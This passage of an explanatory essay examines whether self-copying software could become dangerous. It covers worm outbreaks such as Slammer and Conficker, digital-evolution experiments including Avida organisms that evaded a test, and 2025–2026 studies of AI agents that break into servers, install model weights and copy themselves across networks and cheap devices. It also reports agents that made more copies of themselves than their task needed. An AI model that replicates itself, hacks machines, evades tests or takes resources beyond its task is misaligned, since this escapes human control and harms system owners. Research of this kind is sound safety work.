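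Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that Code Red and its later strains cost more than $2.6 billion. That would be about $7,200 for each of the 359,000 computers, which seems high for a program that a restart could remove. The total also covers an unrelated worm called Code Red II, which left infected machines open to intruders, so it is not a good measure of what copying alone did.

### Slammer's first three minutes

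Slammer, also called Sapphire, is stronger evidence because it had no malicious payload. It began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. Moore, Paxson and colleagues estimated in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, in the first minute. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, which is a minimum.

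If nothing slowed the doubling, the time to go from one machine to 75,000 would be

8.5 × log₂(75,000) = 8.5 × 16.2 ≈ 138 seconds,

or 2 minutes and 18 seconds. There would be about 130 copies after one minute and nearly 18,000 after two.

The growth equation takes account of the shrinking supply of new machines. A doubling time of 8.5 seconds corresponds to a K of (ln 2)/8.5, or about 0.082 per second, which is 4.9 per minute. (Moore and colleagues give a rate of 7 per minute, but that matches the number of doublings per minute, not K.) The solution of the equation is

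a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T))),

where T is the moment when half of the vulnerable machines have the worm. Starting from one machine in 75,000, the worm reaches half of them at 138 seconds, when uninterrupted doubling would have reached them all. It reaches 90% after about 2 minutes and 45 seconds.

In reality, Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its growth fitted the equation well at first. After about three minutes, though, its copies were sending more than 55 million probes per second, and its spread slowed because many networks could not carry any more traffic.

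The traffic that Slammer generated as it spread caused the damage. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights, interference with elections, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network, and a breakdown of the data-entry terminals used by emergency call handlers in Bellevue, Washington. Most of the disruption happened because one or more infected machines inside an organisation filled its connection to the outside world. According to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the researchers' analysis of the worm found "no intent to harm its infected hosts". Nobody identified the worm's author, so we don't know whether they intended the wider disruption, but the code contained no instruction to cause it beyond the instruction to spread.

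Slammer was far faster than Code Red but probably infected fewer machines. It had already found nearly everything it could infect.

### A worm that was meant to help

In August 2003, while the Blaster worm was spreading among Windows computers, somebody released a second worm, Nachi (also known as Welchia), to clean up after it. According to Smarter MSP, a trade blog, Nachi removed Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch for the flaw that both worms used, and was programmed to delete itself starting on 1 January 2004.

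Nachi's search for machines to repair produced enormous amounts of traffic. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that the worm brought web services almost to a standstill on 50,000 computers in the US Navy and Marine Corps network. The Navy had been testing Microsoft's repair and was about to install it. A Navy official quoted in Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) called the result an "unintentional denial-of-service attack". Such an attack floods a system with so much traffic that nobody can use it. This was the network's first serious shutdown.

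The Department of Veterans Affairs had coped with Blaster, but its network could not handle the load from Nachi. Nachi also disrupted the State Department's visa processing and forced Air Canada staff to check in passengers by hand.

Nachi comes close to a controlled test of the effects of copying, because its payload was useful. According to Smarter MSP, Blaster had not even infected the Navy's system. If so, Nachi had nothing to remove there, and its spread alone caused the shutdown. In a 2003 post to a security mailing list, *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, the computer scientist Nicholas Weaver, who had also studied Slammer, called the Navy's experience the "final nail in the coffin" for the idea of releasing worms for defence.

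### Worms built to do harm

The costliest worms had destructive payloads. In these cases the author supplied the harm and copying supplied the scale.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in November 2008, assembled millions of computers into a botnet, a network of infected machines that someone can control remotely. Its creators could have used the botnet to attack websites or steal data on a huge scale, but they made little use of it before abandoning it. The harm was therefore mainly the work of defending against the worm and cleaning it up.

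Mirai (2016) built a botnet from cameras, home routers and similar devices, with about 600,000 infected at its peak. The devices usually kept working, and the harm came from people using them to flood chosen targets with traffic. In October 2016, one such attack made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for several hours. Copying made the attack strong, but a person decided to launch it and chose the target.

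WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries in May 2017 and displayed a demand for payment to unlock them. It disrupted at least a third of England's hospital trusts, the bodies that run public hospitals, and led to roughly 19,000 cancelled appointments. The worm could not distinguish hospitals from other places, and it locked files there because their computers were vulnerable.

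NotPetya, released a month later, looked like another demand for money, but its victims had no reliable way to recover their data. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military for it. The attack targeted Ukraine but spread through the internal networks of international companies. The shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers, and the Russian oil company Rosneft also reported an attack. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion, about four times the estimate for Code Red and its later strains.

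Most of the loss from NotPetya came from harm that somebody had built into the program. But if the governments' account is right, much of it fell on organisations that were not the intended targets. A threat model based only on the attackers' goals would have predicted damage in Ukraine but missed a large part of the total loss.

### How the outbreaks ended

| Outbreak | What stopped the rapid growth | What happened afterwards |
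|---|---|---|
| Xerox worm | A stop signal that the researchers had built in | They wrote a monitoring program to limit later worms |
| Morris worm | Fixes written mainly by university programmers | Most sites were clear after two days |
| Code Red | A rule in its own code, when few vulnerable servers were left | It returned on 1 August 2001 and in later months |
| Slammer | It ran short of network capacity and new machines | Filters reduced the remaining traffic |
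| Nachi | Repairs to the machines it could use | Its code told it to delete itself in 2004 |
| Conficker | Security researchers took over the addresses its authors used to send commands, and people repaired machines | Nearly a million machines still had it six years later |
| Mirai | Other people's botnets competed for the same devices | The authors had published the code, so new versions kept appearing |
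| WannaCry | A researcher registered a web address that worked as an off switch | Some unrepaired machines went on spreading it |
| NotPetya | It ran out of connected machines that it could infect | Companies rebuilt their systems |

People stopped some of these outbreaks, but several had already reached most of the machines available to them. A small addition to the growth equation helps to explain why. If each infected machine stays infected for an average time L, then one early copy produces about K × L others, so

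R ≈ K × L.

To get R below 1 by cleaning machines alone, defenders have to clean each infected machine in less than 1/K on average, which is about 33 minutes for Code Red and 12 seconds for Slammer. Many sites began to filter Slammer's traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every vulnerable machine, so the filters reduced the load on networks without preventing infections.

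Repairing machines before a worm arrives works better, because it lowers K. For Code Red's return in August, Staniford and colleagues estimated K at 0.7 per hour, down from 1.8 in July. They inferred that a little under 40% as many machines were vulnerable as in July. Moore and colleagues found slower progress in their survey, where only 32% of a sample had been repaired just before the second outbreak. They also counted about 275,000 infected computers on the outbreak's first day, so the estimate based on K probably overstated how many machines had been repaired.

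Warnings can also fail to get through. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm, but the message arrived too late because the worm had clogged the network. Many sites had disconnected to protect themselves, which also cut them off from the instructions that programmers at Berkeley began sending within 12 hours.

### Why some infections lasted for years

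Code Red was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month and start again on the 1st. Each copy relied on its host machine's clock, and some of those clocks were wrong, so a few copies kept spreading through the quiet period and started the next outbreak. This got the worm around its stopping rule without the planning an agent might have used.

Many owners also did not know that their machines were involved. Moore and colleagues found that the number of active infections rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening. Real web servers run all night, so these were probably office computers whose users did not know they were running web server software. The proportion of repaired machines rose to 64% after the second outbreak, but by mid-August it ranged from 66% in the United Kingdom to 13% in China.

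Worms also affected one another. Code Red II infected the same kinds of machine as Code Red and was programmed to die out in October 2001. After it did, Code Red became more common again, according to slides by Vern Paxson at ICIR, a research centre in California. According to other ICIR slides, the arrival of Blaster in 2003 led to the clean-up of 80% of a later wave of Code Red II, presumably because Blaster made people repair their computers.

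Conficker is the best-documented case of a worm persisting after its creators lost interest in it. In early 2011, more than five million computers still had some version of it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) measured how quickly infections disappeared in different countries, using the infected machines' continuing attempts to contact their controllers. In the median country, the number of infections fell by 37% a year. At that rate it halves about every 18 months, so a million infections would take some 15 years to fall below a thousand.

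Some of that decline may have come from people replacing old computers and operating systems rather than from efforts against Conficker. Several countries had set up centres to help people clean infected machines, but the researchers found "no evidence for the impact of the leading remediation efforts" (quoted in The Register, 2015). Differences between countries in technological development and the use of unlicensed software explained much more. About 284,000 of the machines also had GameOver Zeus, another abandoned botnet program, so the conditions that let one infection last probably let others last too.

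People have little reason to look for an infection when their computer still works. NotPetya's victims had to rebuild their machines at once, while someone with Conficker could keep using the same computer for years. Mozi, a botnet of household devices, is a more recent example. An update in late 2023 was supposed to dismantle it, but infected devices were still spreading it more than two years later, even though nobody was maintaining it.

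### Limits of the evidence

No worm came close to ending a society or reaching Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe. Even the $10 billion in damage from NotPetya was around 0.01% of the world's economic output that year. Copying alone did less harm still, mostly crashed machines, blocked networks and lost working time, and the worst of it usually passed within hours or days.

Even the sizes of the outbreaks are uncertain. Researchers usually count internet addresses, and one computer may use several over time. In August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw Code Red coming from about two million addresses over two weeks, but from no more than about 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Counts over a single day, such as the 359,000 in July, are more reliable.

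Experts often warned that an outbreak could have been much worse. Weaver noted that a slightly larger Slammer could have erased the hard drives of the machines it infected, and experts told Hoy and colleagues that with a few changes the Morris worm could have erased files. These warnings are sound, but the extra harm would have come from destructive code that a person chose to write. They are evidence of what a malicious author could do with copying, and add little to the case that copying is catastrophic by itself.

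Each worm also had a human author, who gave it the ability to copy itself and released it. When a worm had several versions, people had usually made the changes, although malware has occasionally changed by accident. These worms show that a program without goals can do billions of dollars' worth of damage, including damage its author did not intend, but they are not evidence that such a program would arise without a person.

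A worm like Slammer could do more harm today than in 2003 if it reached critical machines, because hospitals, payments and power supplies now depend more heavily on computers. But it could still infect only machines with a particular weakness, and it could not look for another way to spread after people repaired them, though a worm driven by a language model might.

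## Whether software copies evolve on their own

A computer worm could evolve a new way to spread without its author's help if its copies varied, passed on their differences, and competed for long enough. The two families of accounts differ on how likely this is. Müller and colleagues expect that AI systems able to copy themselves could begin to evolve, while Boudry and Friederich point out that near-perfect copies differ too little for selection to favor some over others.

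The important question for a threat model is whether software evolution would be open-ended, meaning that it would keep producing new abilities instead of settling on one good copier. Biologists and computer scientists have studied this since around 1990, mostly in simulations that isolate the programs from real computers.

### Tierra's parasites

In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer with room in its memory for 60,000 instructions. He wrote an 80-instruction program that only copied itself, and put one copy in the memory. Tierra made about one random change for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. When the memory was 80% full, with about 375 programs, Tierra began deleting the oldest and most error-prone ones.

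Within a few million steps, programs only 45 instructions long appeared. The original program measured its own length by searching for a pattern that marked its end. A single error could turn the marker in front of its copying routine into that same pattern. A program with this error measured itself as 45 instructions long and copied only that much, which left out the copying routine. Its offspring could still reproduce by using the copying routine of a complete program close enough in memory, because programs in Tierra could run each other's code but not overwrite it.

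Ray called the short programs parasites. He had not designed their relationships with other programs. Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites, and a 51-instruction descendant of the first parasite got around the resistance. Later, other programs took over the parasites' running time and drove them to extinction.

He had designed nearly everything else, though, including the first program and a language meant to survive random changes. He also decided how a program's running time depended on its length, which affected whether selection favoured short programs or long ones.

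### Organisms that stopped copying during a test

Avida, a later system, gives its programs, or "digital organisms", extra running time for doing simple calculations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to stop a population from evolving faster copying. His system ran each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

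Copying rates held steady for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the inputs in the main environment varied. Organisms that stopped copying when they received the test inputs passed the test and then copied quickly in the main environment. After Ofria made the test inputs random too, the most successful organisms performed the calculations that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that copied faster than its ancestors.

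Ofria's organisms were short programs with no representation of a test or of him. They came to behave differently under test because his rule deleted the fast copiers that copied quickly during the test and kept those that did not. If an AI agent behaved this way, we might suspect that it had recognised the test and decided to hide something, but the behaviour alone is not enough to establish intent. A safety test can also produce the behaviour it is meant to catch, if its results determine which variants survive and its inputs are easy to tell from real ones.

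### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray and Ofria started with programs that could already copy themselves, but in *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started with random code. They filled a simulated "soup" with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes and treated each string as a program in a very simple language. Without setting a goal or rewarding any behavior, they repeatedly joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite either half, and then separated the halves.

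In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the pool of programs within 16,000 rounds. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds, so self-copiers were rarely there by chance at the start. Takeovers were about as common without background mutation, and the researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers has since weakened this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copier as soon as it appears, without waiting for it to take over. They then compared the original method with several kinds of random search:

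| How the programs arose | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs ran in pairs and changed each other | 5 million |
| New random strings, with every byte value equally likely | 29 million |
| New random strings, with about half the bytes being instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful number made more common | 94,000 |
| Random changes to 1 byte in 200, with every value equally likely | 950 million |
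| Random changes to 1 byte in 200, with the same useful values made more common | 1.9 million |

Random search did better than the original method when the researchers chose suitable odds for each byte, and much worse when they did not. A self-copier still needed interaction between programs to spread through the soup. So the first copier may arise by chance alone, but its takeover depends on an environment that lets it overwrite its neighbours.

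Whether self-copiers arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw them arise in several languages, including the instruction set of the Z80, a real computer chip, which they simulated. On the simulated Z80, early self-copiers often gave way to others that used a more efficient copying instruction, so selection sometimes improved how programs copied. But no self-copier appeared after billions of runs in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest one the researchers could write by hand in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long. They wrote a 25-byte one in a modified version of the language, but none arose by chance in that version either.

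A string of 25 specific bytes has one chance in 256^25, or about 10^60, of appearing in a single random draw. Many different strings might work, which improves the odds, but each added byte makes any specific string 256 times less likely. These experiments make it plausible that very short copiers can arise without a designer, but they give little reason to expect the same of a program the size of a modern worm, let alone a language model.

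### The error threshold

Once a copier exists, evolution needs some copying errors, but too many will destroy what selection has preserved.

Spiegelman's laboratory, whose drug-resistant RNA was Lewontin's example of selection, showed in 1967 that RNA can lose most of its length when selected for fast copying. The researchers let RNA from a virus that infects bacteria multiply in a tube, moved a small sample to a fresh tube and repeated this 74 times, allowing less and less time for copying. The RNA didn't have to infect bacteria to be copied in the tubes, and shorter strands took less time to copy. By the end, it had lost 83% of its length and could no longer infect bacteria. Like the parasites in Tierra, it had lost parts it didn't need in its surroundings.

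The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how long a message selection can maintain. Suppose that:

- L is the length of the message in symbols.
- u is the chance of an error in copying any one symbol.
- s is the number of copies the best variant makes for each copy an average competitor makes.

The chance that a copy has no errors is (1 − u)^L, which is close to e^(−uL) when u is small. The best variant therefore makes about s × e^(−uL) perfect copies for each copy a competitor makes. It keeps its place only if this is more than 1, so

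L < ln(s) / u.

If s = 10 and u = 0.001, the limit is about 2,300 symbols. A message of 2,000 symbols would produce 1.35 perfect copies for each copy a competitor made, so selection would preserve it. A message of 3,000 symbols would produce only 0.5, and errors would accumulate until the best variant disappeared, even though it copies ten times as fast as its competitors.

Raising the advantage s from 10 to 100 only doubles the limit, to about 4,600, while cutting the error rate to a tenth raises it tenfold, to about 23,000. The formula assumes that every error is harmful. If 40% of errors made no difference, only the other 60% would count, and the first limit would rise from 2,300 to about 3,800.

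Tierra was well below the limit. Even at its highest copying-error rate, a program of 80 instructions had about a 92% chance of being copied perfectly. Ordinary software is even further below the limit because computers make so few errors when they copy files. These errors are too rare to supply much useful variation, and nearly all of them break the program.

### Why ordinary programs break

Machine code, the form in which a processor runs a program, often refers to exact positions in memory. If an instruction sends the processor to position 4,096 and an error changes that number, the processor runs whatever is at the new position. Ray called such code "brittle". In Tierra he replaced exact positions with short patterns, so a program could look for the nearest match, and he limited the language to 32 instructions.

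*Darwin Inside the Machines* (Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami, 2011) compares how well different kinds of code tolerate random changes. In languages designed for artificial life, several percent to several tens of percent of changes leave the program working, compared with a fraction of one percent in the machine code of ordinary PCs.

The gap widens when a new ability takes several changes and the program has to keep working after each one. If 30% of changes leave the program working, about 1 in 37 sequences of three changes will too, compared with 1 in 8 million if only 0.5% do. Most of those sequences will not lead to anything useful.

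Iliopoulos and colleagues argued that malware had hardly evolved, mainly because copying produced no new behaviour for selection to act on. Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007, and as far as the researchers knew, people had designed all of them. Many viruses did change in appearance from copy to copy, because their writers had built in ways to disguise the code, but every copy still did the same things.

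Computer viruses have had enough time to evolve. In one experiment, a strain of bacteria took about 31,500 generations to evolve the ability to feed on a new substance. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimated that computer viruses could go through that many generations within weeks. They thought someone could deliberately build malware able to evolve, and that it could be very hard to detect, but they knew only of failed attempts. They also thought evolution might mostly make such malware harmless, as often happens with diseases.

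### Macro viruses that changed by accident

Macro viruses were the one large exception to the rule that malware does not change by itself. They consisted of macros, which are small programs stored inside documents, for example to automate tasks in Microsoft Word. In the late 1990s, macro viruses were among the most common viruses in the world, and many of their variants arose without anyone writing them.

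Bontchev, in *Macro Virus Identification Problems*, explained why macro viruses could survive damage. The copying code was usually only a few lines long, so a random error was likely to fall somewhere else. Virus writers often repeated those lines in several macros, and they could make Word skip a line it could not run. Chess, in *Mushy Mutating Macros*, compared machine code to an eggshell, which cracks under pressure, and macro code to clay, which only changes shape.

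New variants arose in several ways:

- Corruption: more than 70 variants of a virus called NPAD existed, and according to Chess nearly all came from damage in copying. About half of its 100 lines were rarely used, so they could be garbled without stopping it from spreading.
- Loss: a bug in the Rapi virus left some of its macros behind when a user saved a document in a certain way. The reduced virus still spread, then lost more macros, and finally reached a stable form.
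- Mixing: Muttik (1999), in *Throwback Thursday*, described viruses that met on one computer and picked up each other's macros. Some viruses even carried around macros from Microsoft's own anti-virus tool.
- Faulty cleaning: some anti-virus programs mistook one virus for another and removed only part of it. In at least one case, what remained was a new working virus.

Accidents of this kind could make a virus harder to detect or more destructive. Iliopoulos and colleagues report that random damage to a copy of CIH, a virus written in machine code, produced a variant that most scanners missed. Bontchev warned that a virus that destroyed nothing could start deleting files if it picked up a macro from a destructive one. Nobody would have intended that change, although a person would still have written the destructive macro.

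Macro viruses could meet all three of Lewontin's conditions for selection. In Chess's hypothetical example, a virus shows a silly message every March, so people find and remove it. On one computer, an innocent macro with the same name happens to replace the one that shows the message. The silent variant goes unnoticed and outlasts the original. Conficker's long survival on computers that still worked suggests that going unnoticed would help a virus persist.

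But the recorded changes were mostly damage, losses and exchanges of parts that people had already written, which falls far short of open-ended evolution. Chess expected that people would keep writing the most important new viruses deliberately, and that accidental evolution would mainly add more variants.

Complex abilities can evolve in software under better conditions. Iliopoulos and colleagues cite experiments in Avida in which programs evolved complicated functions from simpler ones within days. The simpler functions had to be reachable through a few mutations, and the experimenters had set up an environment that rewarded particular behaviours. Macro viruses spread through computers that offered no such series of steps.

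### Whether language models remove the brittleness

A language model trained on large amounts of working code can make changes that are much more likely to work than random ones. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when such a model supplies the variation. They used Core War, a 1984 game in which small programs called warriors fight inside a simulated computer. A warrior wins if it crashes the others and is the last one running.

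Random evolution is difficult in Redcode, the game's language. Ray had used Redcode as an example of a language that only looks small. It has about ten basic commands, but about 100 billion possible instructions if we count the numbers attached to them.

Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, a short manual for Redcode and an existing warrior, and asked it to try to improve the warrior. A simulator then scored the new version. In a battle of N warriors lasting T steps, the warriors still running at each step share N/T points equally. If one of two warriors crashes halfway through, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. The system kept the best warrior of each of many behavioural types and repeated the process.

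Without selection, a warrior the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of only 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors. The researchers then evolved warriors against each human-written one separately, using 1,000 rounds of changes and tests. Of the human-written warriors, 89% lost to at least one evolved warrior, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 28% of them.

In a second experiment, each new warrior fought all the previous champions of its line. Over 96 runs, the warriors became better on average against human-written opponents they had never faced, and one of the best beat about 80% of those opponents. Warriors from different runs also came to perform more alike, though their code remained just as varied. This convergence resembles Hendrycks's fitness convergence, but it was weak and appeared only across many runs.

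Selection clearly contributed a great deal, because the same model did badly in single attempts. The model's contribution is harder to isolate. Kumar and colleagues note that most random changes break a program of this kind, and they cite evidence that a language model's knowledge can speed up a search through such programs by orders of magnitude. So a language model can remove much of the brittleness that kept earlier software from evolving.

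It does so by reintroducing some deliberate design. The model made each change to improve the warrior, so on Godfrey-Smith's account, selection explains less of the result than it does in Tierra. The experimenters also decided what counted as success and which warriors had descendants. Boudry and Friederich could reasonably call this breeding, as Boudry did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Still, the model's goal in each edit did not have to last beyond that edit. The line of warriors improved over many rounds even though the model did not plan the next round or remember the last one.

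Core War programs cannot run outside their simulator, and the experimenters supplied both the model and the computing time. Outside the experiment, survival could replace the experimenters' score, but a line of programs evolving this way would still need a steady supply of computers and access to a capable model.

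## Whether AI systems can copy themselves, and who tells them to

An evolving line of programs needs computers to run on, and a language model that could install itself on new machines would find its own. Researchers tested this ability repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, distinguishes capability (whether a system can copy itself if it tries) from propensity (whether it tries).

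Accounts in which an AI system copies itself as a means to a goal need evidence that the system would choose to do so. Selection does not depend on that choice, so a system that copied itself well on somebody's orders could still become common.

### Testing the steps separately

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-copying into four abilities: obtaining resources such as computing power, getting a model's weights out of the system where they are stored, setting the model up on new machines, and keeping it running there. The RepliBench paper reports that in 15 of the 20 families of tasks, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

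Ten attempts is a generous allowance. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a 50% chance of at least one success means

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.5, so p ≈ 0.067.

If copying takes four steps of this difficulty, an agent with ten attempts at each step would complete all four about 6% of the time, while an agent with one attempt at each would do so in about one of every 50,000 runs. RepliBench scored the steps separately, so its results are compatible with either figure.

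Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole sequence in 2025, and 11 of 32 AI systems succeeded. One system, built on the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B, succeeded in 70% of attempts. The researchers mostly instructed the systems to copy themselves, but they also reported cases of a system doing so without an explicit instruction. They gave the systems direct access to the target machine, so the systems did not have to break into it, as a worm would.

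### Breaking into the next machine

Air and colleagues tested copying that also required a break-in. They used a single prompt to tell an agent to get into a server they had made vulnerable and set up a working copy of a model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

| Model directing the run | Weights it copied | Runs in which it refused | Successes in the other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
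| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 36 | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 43 | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 4 of 40 | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 46 of 82 | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 77 of 124 | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 11 of 59 | 16 of 48 (33%) |

The 81% for Opus 4.6 shows how quickly capability rose, but Opus did not copy itself. It ran on its maker's computers and had no access to its own weights, so it installed Qwen, an open-weight model. In the comparison of genes to a page on a photocopier, Opus was the photocopier and Qwen was the page. Any later generations would have depended on Qwen's skill at breaking into servers.

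Qwen's own results are therefore the better guide to whether copying could continue. If each copy can attack n servers before somebody removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability p, then

R = n × p.

With a 19% success rate, a copy of the larger Qwen model would need to attack six servers for R to exceed 1. The success rate fell to 9% when a copy on the second machine attacked a third, and to 6% at the next step, where a copy would need to attack about 16. These rates exclude refusals, which were common, with the model refusing in 327 of 421 runs at the last step.

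Air and colleagues also ran an unbroken chain of copies with the smaller Qwen model. They gave one prompt to an agent in Canada, which copied itself to a server in the United States. That copy broke into a server in Finland, and the copy there broke into one in India. Each copy passed the original prompt to the next. The chain ran for 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help before the researchers stopped it.

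In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a Toronto-led team (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) tested how a worm spreads through a whole network. They built the worm around an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics processor, then released it 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common security weaknesses. On average, it gained control of 23.1 machines and placed working copies of itself on 20.4.

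The longest line of descent was seven generations, and the average run reached about five. If every generation had grown by the same factor, 20.4 copies over five generations would imply an R of about 1.5. This estimate is rough because the number of uninfected machines fell during each run.

Unlike earlier worms, the Toronto worm generated a different attack for each machine, so fixing one weakness would not have stopped it. It also ran its model on the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing. Scientific American quotes David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not involved in the study, calling it a "wake-up call".

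### Copying onto cheap devices

Most computers lack a graphics processor that can run a capable model, which greatly limits where such a worm could spread. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked at cheaper hardware. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (12 October 2026), Zhou and Freeman argued that small models might be only months away from copying themselves between devices such as smart ovens and television boxes.

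They reported three main results:

- A model with 9 billion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights, got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware.
- The researchers ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 television boxes, each holding part of it. The boxes cost about $55 each, or $825 in all.
- On a closed network of eight simulated Android devices, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the whole copying cycle and reached all eight in four of five trials.

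Together, the television boxes produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, a 100-word answer would take more than five minutes. If making one new copy required 100,000 tokens of planning and checking, the boxes would need about three days.

Zhou and Freeman therefore expect the number of copies to take days to double. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would take about seven weeks to become 75,000, the number of machines that Slammer infected within minutes. They argue that the copies would still be hard to shut down because there would be no central point to switch off.

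The network test supports a more limited conclusion than the post's title. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the simulated devices were too small for it. The devices also had an entry point that required no login, so the researchers describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success. The test also had only five trials, and four successes would be unsurprising with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

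Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, and that small self-copying models may be possible soon afterwards. They call the date a rough estimate. The rise from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 in Palisade's test makes rapid improvement believable, but a small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have passed only a simplified test. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes the post's acknowledgement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

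### The security experts' objections

Many security experts thought the targets were too easy. One of them, Jamieson O'Reilly, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" (Futurism, *Be Fruitful and Multiply*). The software executive Gregory Kurtzer said the October experiment "was engineered to succeed", pointing out that Anthropic's own software had started the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the machines were open to anyone (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*).

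Air and colleagues largely accept this criticism of their targets. Each server had one simple weakness and none of the defences a company would normally add. The prompt also gave the agent the server's name. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines that were reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues expect this search to be the main obstacle.

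However, Code Red, Mirai and Conficker spread through machines that their owners had neglected, and did not have to breach a well-defended company. A worm does not need a high success rate against typical machines if it can find enough weak ones to keep R above 1. The experiments do not show whether enough weak machines can also run a capable model.

The other main objection is about the size of large language models (LLMs). Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an expert named Watkins: "Replicating a full LLM is not like copying a small worm across a network." Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's network would probably produce enough traffic to attract attention.

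The Slammer worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, while the weights of the larger Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes, nearly 300 million times as much. Sending them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 16 minutes. In Palisade's experiment, the whole copying process took between 30 and 60 minutes.

Air and colleagues reply that companies that work with AI routinely move large models, so the traffic might not stand out. They also cite a report that companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder. Their point about traffic is weaker for an ordinary office network, where nobody has a reason to move 119 gigabytes to a server that has never run a model.

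Smaller models are easier to move but less capable. Saxton installed one with a billion parameters, a 768-megabyte file, on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One evening's test of one model proves little, but it illustrates the trade-off. In 2026, the models that could be copied most easily were poor at following a long series of steps, and the best models were too large for most machines. The October projection implies that this trade-off will soon become less severe.

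Size matters much less to agents that copy only text files and use a model running somewhere else.

### Copying that nobody requested

Kurtzer's point that researchers told the programs to spread applies to most of this work, but not to *Dive into the Agent Matrix*. In that study, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models realistic jobs without telling them to copy themselves. In one job, the agent ran an online service and had to keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. Adding copies of its own service was a sensible way to do this, and the agent had permission to manage the computers involved. The researchers tested whether it would make more copies than the job needed.

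Over half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies of themselves than necessary. Qwen-2.5-72b and Claude Sonnet 4 both restored the service in all ten of their trials, but Qwen made 66 copies in total, exceeding the necessary number every time, while Claude made 20 and never exceeded it. A test that recorded only whether the models could copy themselves would have given them the same score.

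To compare models, Zhang and colleagues used a risk score,

Φ = S × (O + C) / 2,

where:

- S is the share of trials in which the agent made at least one copy.
- O is the share in which it made more copies than it needed.
- C is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Because C depends on the total, one bad trial can raise the score a lot. GPT-4o made too many copies in only one of ten trials but scored 0.55. It made 38 copies in total, and probably about 20 of them came from that one trial.

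When the researchers forbade four of the models to use the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying and o4-mini went from copying in 90% of trials to 20%. Qwen3-32b still copied in 90% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4 in all of them. A threat of shutdown reduced copying in three of the four models and did not increase it in the fourth. In this job at least, the extra copies look more like poor judgement about how much capacity to add than an attempt to survive.

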